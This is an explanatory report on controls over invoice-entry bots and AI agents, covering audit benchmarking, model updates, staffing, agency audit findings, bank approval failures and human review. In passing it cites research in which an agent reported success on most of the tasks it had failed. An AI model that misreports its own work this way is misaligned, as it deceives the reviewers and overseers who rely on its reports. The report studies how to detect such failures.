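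Relying on an earlier test of an automated control is called benchmarking. Under the PCAOB standard, the auditor first tests the control to establish a baseline. In later years, the auditor may skip that test after verifying that the control hasn't changed. The company also needs effective general controls over program changes, access to programs and computer operations, and the auditor has to keep testing those. Benchmarking therefore replaces some testing of the control with testing whether anyone could have altered it. Amendments to the standard that take effect on 15 December 2026 don't change the benchmarking rules.

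An automated control can fail even if its code hasn't changed. The PCAOB gives the example of a program that calculates interest from a table of rates, which will produce wrong results if the table is wrong. Another control might assume that every amount in a file is positive, and stop working when the file includes a credit. The auditor therefore has to establish a new baseline from time to time. SAPinsider's *Develop an Effective SAP Automated Controls Benchmarking Strategy* notes that the standard sets no fixed interval for this, and that benchmarking is typically unavailable for high-risk areas such as revenue.

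The PCAOB also warns auditors not to infer that a control works because they found no errors in the accounts. If none of the 48 sampled invoices arrived twice, the sample could be clean even if somebody had switched off the duplicate rule, so the company has to enter a duplicate to test it.

Although these rules apply to controls, the reasoning also works for a bot that enters data. The bot runs the same script each time, so a test on each kind of invoice is good evidence of how it will handle the next invoice of that kind. But the ledger's maker can swap two date boxes without touching the script, so the test remains good evidence only if both the ledger and the bot are unchanged. *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Robotic Process Automation* (Eulerich, Gruene and Wood, 2024) recommends testing every change before release and having someone other than the developer release it. It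 also recommends regular tests of all relevant bots, which would help when something outside the bot has changed.

### Automated but variable

An agent can treat the same invoice differently on two runs, even though it may look like an automated control because no person does the work. If it misreads one Harlow invoice in 20, a single test has a 95 percent chance of passing. It takes 59 tests to have a 95 percent chance of seeing the mistake at least once.

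To estimate how the agent will do on a typical day, those tests should each use a different invoice. Running ten invoices six times each also makes 60 tests, but they give less information because agents' failures tend to cluster on certain tasks. If the correlation between runs of the same invoice is 0.5, a standard formula shows that the 60 tests give about as much information as 17 tests on different invoices (60 ÷ (1 + 5 × 0.5)).

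The PCAOB lists three features that make a control suitable for benchmarking. An agent does worse than a bot on each:

| Feature | Bot | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor can match the control to a defined program | The script | A prompt, a model and the software around them |
| The program rarely changes | Mostly up to the company | Also up to the model's vendor |
| A reliable record shows when it last changed | The script's version history | The prompt's history, plus the model version if the vendor reports it |

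The same reasoning wouldn't justify testing an agent only once, even if it met all three conditions, because an unchanged agent can still give a different answer. Treating it like a clerk isn't quite right either, because a vendor can replace the model behind every invoice at once, while a company with ten clerks rarely replaces them all overnight. An agent therefore needs regular sampling, as a clerk does, and strict control over changes, as a program does.

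In COSO's guidance, *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI*, Emett and colleagues (2026) advise companies to treat a model's output as a claim that needs evidence. For software that reads invoices, they suggest checking a sample for accuracy every month, but they give no sample sizes. They also expect companies to move from pass or fail towards tolerances, such as an acceptable error rate. A tolerance of 0.5 percent would require a sample of 600 invoices with no errors, or about 950 if the company allows one error.

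KPMG's *COSO releases GenAI roadmap* (2026) stresses that the COSO document is not a formal framework and that methods for testing AI are still evolving. Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* recommends continuous monitoring instead of occasional tests, and suggests that managers agree early with their auditors on what evidence will be sufficient. That seems wise while the rules are unsettled. Audit firms largely believe that existing US standards let them use AI in their own audits, but according to CalCPA, a California accountants' association, the PCAOB hasn't formally confirmed this. In May 2026, Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* reported that dozens of comment letters had urged the PCAOB to act on AI and other risks.

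Some of the suggested evidence is weaker for agents than it sounds. If AI matches 950 records and a person redoes 48 of the matches, the company still depends on the AI for the other 902. Yet Emett and colleagues would define this company as not relying on AI for matching, because a person redoing even a sample of the matches meets their definition.

Crowe's *AI for ICFR*, from another accounting firm, lists exception logs as audit evidence for agents that people monitor without approving each result. But these logs would miss failures that an agent reports as successes, which Kumar and colleagues found to be common. A random sample of completed work would be much better evidence.

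### What a model update does to old evidence

Suppose the company has checked 3,000 of an agent's invoices and found no errors, which puts the upper bound on the error rate at 0.1 percent. The vendor then replaces the model. The company has checked none of the new model's work. If it checks 48 invoices a day and finds no errors, the upper bound will be 6 percent after one day and 0.6 percent after ten.

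The old results are still useful, since the two models may well be similar, but nobody knows how similar they are on this company's invoices. Combining the old and new checks can therefore hide a problem with the new model. If the new model gets one of its first 48 invoices wrong, its observed error rate is 2.1 percent, but the combined rate is one error in 3,048, or 0.03 percent.

A new prompt or a redesigned screen raises the same problem, although a small change may justify a smaller retest. The company should record the model version, prompt and screen version with every invoice so it knows which checks still apply. If the vendor allows it, the company should also fix the model version and decide when to switch. The FRC likewise recommends that audit firms monitor updates and control whether and how their tools receive them.

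Emett and colleagues recommend assessing changes, including those made by vendors, before they take effect. In one of their illustrative cases, a vendor's update to character-recognition software made a legal team's system worse at reading contracts. The team found the problem through quarterly monitoring and returned to the old version within 24 hours. But with quarterly checks, the worse version could have been running for up to three months before the team noticed.

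The company can retest an agent much faster than it tested the original, because it already knows the right answers for 3,000 invoices. It can run the new model on them in a test copy of the ledger and have a script compare the results. It should also rerun the old model, since an agent that got an invoice right once might get it wrong the next time. Running both would cost about $420 at the 7 cents an invoice that Průcha and colleagues paid in model fees.

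Suppose the new model gets eight invoices wrong and the old one gets two others wrong. If the models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen about 11 percent of the time, so this isn't strong evidence that the new model is worse. But the company can reject the update without proving that the new model is worse. Eight errors in 3,000 invoices put the upper bound on the new model's error rate at about 0.5 percent, and the company can decide whether that is acceptable.

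The stored invoices become less useful if developers keep adjusting the prompt until they all pass, because the agent may then do well on those invoices and worse on new ones. The company should hold some back from the developers and add recent ones as suppliers change their layouts. It should also take larger samples of live work after an update. Checking 150 invoices a day for four days would give 600 results, enough to put the upper bound on the error rate at 0.5 percent if all of them are right.

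Frequent model updates limit how much evidence a company can collect about each model from live work. If the company changes models four times a year, each one handles invoices for about 62 working days. At 48 checks a day, that allows about 3,000 checks, so even with no errors, the bound can't fall much below 0.1 percent. Keeping one model for a year would allow about 12,000 checks and a bound of 0.025 percent, but the company would miss a year of improvements.

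KPMG (2026) reports that some early adopters avoid much of the problem by having AI write ordinary code, because auditors can verify code that gives the same result each time. A company can then benchmark the script much as it would any other program. A new model doesn't affect the existing evidence unless the company uses it to rewrite the script.

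## The people who check, and how well they do it

On the hypothetical day, the bot leaves 50 invoices for people to finish, and the company picks another 48 to compare with the original documents. Somebody also has to run the bot and repair it when it breaks. Companies and government agencies have often been vague about who does this work and how long it takes.

### Four jobs around a bot

An exception handler finishes the work items the bot couldn't. If an invoice has no supplier number, the handler might look through old orders or phone the supplier. The bot has already done the easy invoices, so the handler needs to understand the accounts, not just the software.

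A quality sampler compares completed records with their source documents. The sampler needs the original invoice, access to the ledger and a clear rule about what counts as an error.

A custodian runs the bot day to day, reads its logs and notices when it has stopped. The US government's *Digital Worker Identity Playbook* tells agencies to assign a custodian and a sponsor to a bot when they create its digital identity. According to Federal News Network, the sponsor is usually an executive accountable for the bot.

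A maintainer changes the script when a screen or a rule changes, then tests it.

In a small company, one person may do several of these jobs. Running the bot and handling its exceptions go together well, because a run of similar exceptions is often the first sign that a screen has changed. Maintaining the bot and sampling its output are a worse combination, because a maintainer who misunderstood which total the bot should enter will probably make the same mistake when checking the finished record.

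### Staffing at three companies

Lacity, Willcocks and Craig studied Telefónica O2 and two other companies in 2015. *Robotic Process Automation at Xchanging* (Willcocks, Lacity and Craig, 2015) describes a British company that did back-office work for the London insurance market. Another of their papers, *Robotic Process Automation*, covers a large European utility that asked to remain anonymous. Blue Prism sponsored all three studies.

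| Company | Bots | Transactions a month | Automation staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telefónica O2 | More than 160 | 400,000 to 500,000 | Three developers |
| Xchanging | 27 | About 70,000 | Four people to build automations, two to run them, three technical staff, and project managers |
| European utility | 300 | About 1 million | A manager, four developers, two controllers, a coordinator and an analyst |

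The Xchanging volume is uncertain. The project leader put it at 70,000, but a table in the same case study lists 120,000 followed by two question marks.

The utility's two controllers ran 300 bots that did the work of about 600 people. They planned the day, decided how many bots to use, and dealt with the business departments about reports and exceptions. The bots handled a million transactions a month, so each controller was responsible for nearly one transaction per second over an eight-hour day. They could watch for bots that had stopped, but they couldn't have checked individual records.

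The central team of nine doesn't include the people elsewhere in the company who still handled exceptions. Before the utility had bots, 25 to 30 people resolved meter readings that its billing system had rejected, such as a reading lower than the previous one. Bots took over the cases that fixed rules could settle, and the utility planned to cut that staff by about 60 percent. If it did, 10 to 12 people still handled exceptions from this one process, more than the whole central team.

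At Xchanging, people handled about 7 percent of the automated work, or about 4,900 of 70,000 cases a month, mostly business exceptions. If each took eight minutes, they would occupy about four full-time staff. People also had to put brokers' data into a standard template before a bot named Poppy could create the forms that brokers use to submit insurance premiums. Another process went from seven staff to two. Willcocks and colleagues explain that it still needed a lot of human work because most of its cases were exceptions.

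Telefónica O2 kept its team small partly by doing less checking. After a SIM swap, staff used to verify that a bar on the customer's account had been removed. Once the company automated the removal of bars, it dropped this check because, as Lacity and colleagues put it, it "made no sense". A bot may well miss fewer bars than a clerk does, but if it misses one, the customer will probably be the first to notice.

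The number of bots per person is therefore a poor guide to how many people a company needs, which depends more on how many exceptions the bots produce and how much a mistake costs. The company with two full-time employees watching a single invoice bot wasn't necessarily wasteful, because its mistakes were so expensive.

### The hours in a day's checking

A company can estimate the daily work around a bot with a simple formula:

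*H* = (*E* × *h* + *S* × *c*) ÷ 60 + *M*

*H* is the total hours, *E* is the number of exceptions, *h* is the minutes needed to handle each one, *S* is the number of sampled items, *c* is the minutes needed to check each one, and *M* is the hours of maintenance.

For the invented day, 50 exceptions at eight minutes each take 400 minutes, and 48 checks at three minutes each take 144. That makes about nine hours, not counting maintenance. If people typed in all 1,000 invoices at four minutes each, they would need about 67 hours.

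| Method | Exceptions | Checking | Entry by hand | Total before maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot, with 48 invoices checked | 6.7 h | 2.4 h | – | 9.1 h |
| Bot, with all 950 checked | 6.7 h | 47.5 h | – | 54.2 h |
| People enter everything | – | – | 66.7 h | 66.7 h |

Checking every invoice uses most of the time the bot saves. Only 12.5 hours remain, and two full-time maintainers would use more than that. Even if the checker finds all six silent errors, the full check takes about eight hours per error, which is worthwhile only if a wrong record costs more than a day's pay. Daily reconciliation finds five of the six errors and takes about 15 minutes of a person's time.

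The comparison puts the bot at a slight disadvantage, because the bottom row doesn't include any checking of the people's work. Clerks make silent errors too. Garza and colleagues' pooled error rate for single entry of medical forms was 0.29 percent of fields. At that rate, about 12 of 1,000 four-field invoices would contain an error.

Each exception takes twice as long as entering an invoice by hand, so the bot stops saving time when about 480 of the 1,000 invoices become exceptions. Two of the 12 live bots that Průcha studied had failure rates well above that. If people had to handle those failures and each took similarly long, the companies would have done better without the bots.

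Maintenance is the hardest part to estimate because repairs usually come all at once, when a screen has changed and exceptions are also piling up. Two days of repairs a month average about 45 minutes per working day, but the work is rarely spread that evenly. If a company has one person for both repairs and exceptions, that person will have the least time for each when both are most needed.

### Checks that existed only on paper

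By December 2022, the US General Services Administration (GSA) had 119 active bots and a policy that required three kinds of checks. Custodians had to review activity logs every week for logic and processing errors. The agency had to monitor each bot against a baseline, so it would get an alert if the bot read, wrote or moved more data than it should. The agency also had to review every bot once a year before approving it for further use.

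The GSA Office of Inspector General reported in 2024 that the agency had not carried out any of the three checks. Custodians couldn't review the logs because nobody had given them access. Managers and staff told the auditors that many of the policy's requirements were unrealistic. In February 2023, about four months after the audit began, the agency published a new policy without the three checks.

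The managers may have been right about the workload. If each bot's log took half an hour to review, reviewing all 119 would take about 60 hours a week. But the agency could have reviewed the riskiest bots weekly and the others less often. The auditors mainly objected that the agency had weakened its rules in response to their questions, without first assessing which checks it needed.

The agency never gave custodians the access they needed, but it was also slow to remove old access. Of the 56 custodians it had assigned to bots that it later retired, 55 kept their access for longer than the 14 days its policy allowed.

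In its reply, GSA agreed with all seven recommendations but disputed part of the finding. It said its controls made it "technically impossible" for a bot to wrongly delete thousands of records before anyone noticed, and that its policy changes had kept the bots secure. The auditors stood by their finding. They answered that they had described mass deletion as a general risk, not something they had found at GSA, and that the description came from guidance by a group GSA had set up. GSA OIG's public list shows four of the seven recommendations as open, including the one to assess whether the monitoring works.

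GSA said in its 2020 financial report that more than 70 bots freed over 240,000 work hours a year. Auditors found in 2023 that GSA had not verified those hours with the people who used the bots. In June 2026, the GSA Office of Inspector General concluded that the agency had taken appropriate corrective action and that no further action was needed. The reviewers examined documents and did limited testing of the new procedures, but they did not publish a new estimate of the hours saved, so the follow-up doesn't confirm the original figure.

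At the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), managers didn't know which bots were in use. They reported 14 bots in March 2022, with estimated savings of 13,644 hours a year. In *HUD's Robotic Process Automation Program Was Not Efficient or Effective* (2023), the department's inspector general found only seven in use, saving about 1,015 hours, or 7 percent of the claim. Of the other seven, offices had abandoned two without using them, three were finished but not yet in use, and HUD had double-counted two that ran as part of another bot's process.

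Most of the missing hours came from a single bot, which HUD expected to save 9,100 hours a year by summarising reports for an audit. The bot took about three years to build, and by then staff had already done the work by hand. HUD also spent at least $489,885 on a bot to email employees who were late with their security training, but nobody had used it yet. If it saved the expected 100 hours a year, it would cost about $980 per hour saved over five years.

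The central team had relied on offices' early estimates and never measured the results. The evaluators got a much better figure, largely by asking the people who used the bots. One user told them that a bot produced inaccurate results and that the office might go back to doing the work by hand. Asking users takes little effort and can reveal problems that don't appear in any log.

Only two HUD employees managed the programme, and both had other duties. The software could store every bot's logs in one place, but neither the officials nor the contractor who ran it realised that it wasn't doing so. The team also didn't know that offices had stopped using two bots, or that another office was doing real work with a bot in a test environment. HUD then stopped funding the contractor, although its own staff couldn't properly maintain bots that broke.

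Federal Times reported that HUD officials said they had made changes but gave no details when asked about staffing. HUD OIG lists all four of its recommendations as open, including the one to store and monitor the logs.

The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) found another gap between expected and actual savings at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Its 2020 report, *Process Automation Benefits Are Not Being Maximized, and Development Processes Need Improvement*, examines a bot that gathers information about whether a company is fit to receive a government contract. The IRS expected the bot to save 11,250 hours a year. TIGTA estimated that it saved 2,740 in its first year, because staff used it for only 1,096 of 2,774 new contracts. The IRS had trained all 224 contracting staff but didn't require them to use the bot, because managers preferred "grass roots acceptance".

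Even the figure of 2,740 hours is partly an assumption, because TIGTA multiplied the number of contracts by the IRS's own estimate of 2.5 hours saved on each. TIGTA also did not test whether the bot was as accurate as the manual process. The GSA and HUD investigations also focused on savings, security and management. They show that agencies neglected their checks, but not how many wrong records resulted.

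### Two Citibank errors that passed human approval

Banks often require one person to enter a transaction and another to approve it, a rule called maker-checker. It makes fraud harder because a dishonest employee needs an accomplice. It should also catch mistakes, but two large errors at Citibank, neither involving a bot, show how it can fail.

In August 2020, Citibank had to pay about $7.8 million in interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon as part of a loan restructuring. Because of how Citibank's software, Flexcube, handled such transactions, staff also had to process a payment of the loan's principal, but direct it to an internal account so that the money would stay in the bank.

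Citibank's Flexcube system sent payments outside the bank by default, according to the law firm Cadwalader. To override this, staff entered the internal account in a field marked "PRINCIPAL". BTW Media reports that the instructions required them to change three fields, but everyone who reviewed the payment mistakenly believed that this one was enough. Citibank sent out about $894 million of principal along with the interest.

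Three people had passed the payment. Armstrong Teasdale's *Multimillion-Dollar Mistake* describes the bank's "six-eye" procedure, in which a maker enters the details, a checker verifies them and an approver does a final review. The screen made the error hard to see. The law firm Lowenstein published a screenshot in which the principal appears to be going to the internal account, as the staff intended.

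Citibank discovered the mistake the next day, after it had sent the money. Some lenders refused to return about $500 million, and a judge ruled in February 2021 that they could keep it. Dickinson Law's *“Bank Error in Your Favor” Only Works in Monopoly* (2022) indicates that this ruling did not stand.

The other error happened in April 2024 and became public in February 2025. Citibank meant to credit a customer's account with $280 but credited it with $81 trillion. A payments employee and a second person assigned to check the transaction before the bank processed it both missed the error. Fortune (2025), citing the Financial Times, reports that a third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances 90 minutes after the payment posted. The bank reversed the payment several hours later, and no money left the bank.

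| | Revlon payment | $81 trillion credit |
|---|---|---|
| Intended amount | $7.8 million | $280 |
| Who passed it | Maker, checker and approver | A payments employee and a checker |
| When the bank noticed | The next day | After 90 minutes |
| What revealed it | A discovery after payment; the cause is unclear | A problem with account balances |
| Did money leave the bank? | Yes | No |

The Revlon reviewers all made the same error, a problem that can also defeat double entry, so the third reviewer added almost nothing. Comparing totals would probably have helped more, because the amount leaving the bank was more than 100 times the interest due. BTW Media reports that the final on-screen warning omitted the total and the fact that the principal would leave the bank.

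The $81 trillion error is stranger, because anyone who read the amount carefully should have noticed it. A range rule with almost any sensible limit would have rejected it. The third employee found it through the account balances, which is closer to reconciliation than to a second approval.

Newspapers rarely report the wrong payments that maker-checker stops, so these famous failures are a biased sample and don't show that it is useless. But according to ThinkAdvisor (2025), an internal Citibank report showed ten near misses of $1 billion or more in a single year, so the $81 trillion credit wasn't a unique lapse.

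### Why people miss rare errors

A checker who looks at 48 of the invented company's invoices a day will come across a silent error about once every three days. Nearly all the other invoices will be right, and experiments suggest that this makes the errors harder to catch.

In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in cluttered pictures. They missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when only one picture in 100 did.

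Part of the problem may be that people who nearly always answer "nothing there" start to give that answer too quickly. When Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, let volunteers correct the answer they had just given, most of the extra misses disappeared. But in *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks*, Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues (2007) found that the extra misses persisted despite several attempts to remove them. Their volunteers needed more evidence before they would say that a target was there, though they could still distinguish targets from clutter as well as before.

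The 30 percent figure may not apply to office work, because comparing an invoice with a ledger entry is different from searching a picture, and a checker who spends three minutes on an invoice has more time to reconsider. Still, people do badly at checking typed data by eye, and silent errors are even rarer in the hypothetical day than the tools were in the experiment's hardest condition.

If the checker did miss 30 percent of errors, checking all 950 invoices would find about four of the six. It would also weaken the evidence from a clean sample. If the checker catches a fraction *d* of errors, the 95 percent upper bound on the error rate becomes about

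3 ÷ (*n* × *d*)

When a checker finds no errors in 48 invoices, the upper bound on the error rate is about 6 percent if the checker catches every error, and about 9 percent if the checker misses 30 percent of them. The company can make up for the missed errors by checking more invoices, but only if it knows roughly what share its checker misses.

A company can measure how well its checker catches errors by planting some. Suppose it adds two invoices with known mistakes to the 48 the checker reviews each day, using copies that can't reach the real accounts. If the checker catches 30 of the 42 errors planted over 21 working days, the detection rate is about 71 percent, give or take 14 points. The planted errors should resemble real ones, since a checker who spots a missing decimal point might still miss a wrong cost code.

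Planting errors may also improve the checking by raising the share of wrong invoices the checker sees from about 0.6 percent to nearly 5 percent. In the 2007 experiments by Wolfe and colleagues, short practice sessions with many targets and immediate feedback helped volunteers later, when targets were rare again. Airports similarly insert images of fake weapons into X-rays of luggage.

Planting errors takes little time here, because the two extra checks take six minutes a day. But the company should tell its staff about the practice in advance, or a checker who finds a planted error may waste an afternoon trying to explain it.

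### Reviewing an agent's work

Many companies still want a person to approve what their agents do. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports a VentureBeat survey of 140 people in August 2026. Among those whose organisations used autonomous agents, 32 percent said they already let some agents make low-risk changes to live systems after automated checks alone. Another 24 percent were building towards that, and 42 percent expected to keep human review for the foreseeable future.

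The first two groups total 56 percent, down from 75 percent in July. A drop that large in one month is questionable because the two surveys reached separate groups of volunteers. More of the August group had the final say over AI purchases, but that doesn't fully explain the drop, since the figure for those decision-makers alone also fell, from 88 to 61 percent. The survey asked about changes to code and systems, and companies may have different rules for ledger entries.

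They have good reason to be cautious. Of the respondents whose organisations tested AI systems before release, 61 percent said at least one agent or language-model feature had passed the tests and then failed in front of customers during the previous year. When asked which kind of spending on reliability would grow most, 30 percent chose human review, the most popular answer. But the survey doesn't show how carefully reviewers check or how many mistakes they catch.

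How much a reviewer can catch depends partly on when they review. A person could watch the agent work, approve each invoice before the agent submits it, or check the saved record afterwards.

Watching an agent work takes about as long as the work itself. The agent in the mammogram study averaged 207 seconds per patient. At that speed, 1,000 work items would take 57.5 hours to watch, not much less than the 67 hours needed to enter the invented company's invoices by hand. One person could watch several agents at once, but would then see less of each. People also tire of watching for rare events. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a clock hand for occasional double jumps, and they missed noticeably more of them after the first half hour.

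Having a person approve each invoice before submission can keep mistakes out of the ledger. But if the agent sends 950 requests a day and the reviewer spends ten seconds on each, the work takes about 2.6 hours. Ten seconds isn't long enough to open an invoice and compare every field. A proper comparison, at three minutes each, would take 47.5 hours, the same as checking a bot's whole output. The company might believe that someone has reviewed every invoice when the reviewer has mostly clicked "approve".

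Asking for approval less often is probably better. Suppose the company requires it only for invoices above £10,000 and those with new bank details, which make up 40 of the 950. The reviewer can then spend three minutes on each and finish in two hours. If two of the six errors are in that group, one request in 20 is wrong instead of one in 158, so the reviewer has more reason to stay alert. The company still needs to reconcile the other 910 invoices and check a random sample of them.

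Reviewers also need the right evidence. The agent that Kumar and colleagues tested on OSWorld reported success on most of the tasks it failed, so its closing message is not enough. Reading the full record of its actions is better, but slow. The agent called its model about 25 times per task, so a reviewer who spent five seconds on each step would need about two minutes per task, and the screenshots might still not show a duplicate entry or an unwanted change to another record.

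For invoices, the reviewer should see the original document and the record saved in the ledger. It may help to hide the agent's explanation until the reviewer has decided, because a plausible explanation could make a wrong total look right. A reviewer checking an agent's draft before submission should also see the full amount the company will pay and the account it will go to, which the Revlon reviewers apparently didn't.

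The company could go further and have the reviewer type each invoice total without seeing the agent's figure, then have software compare the two. This is double entry for a single field. Checking all 950 invoices at 20 seconds each would take about 5.3 hours. It wouldn't catch a wrong supplier or cost code, but it would give the company an independent check on every payment amount when invoices arrive as images and there is no separate record of the amount to reconcile against.
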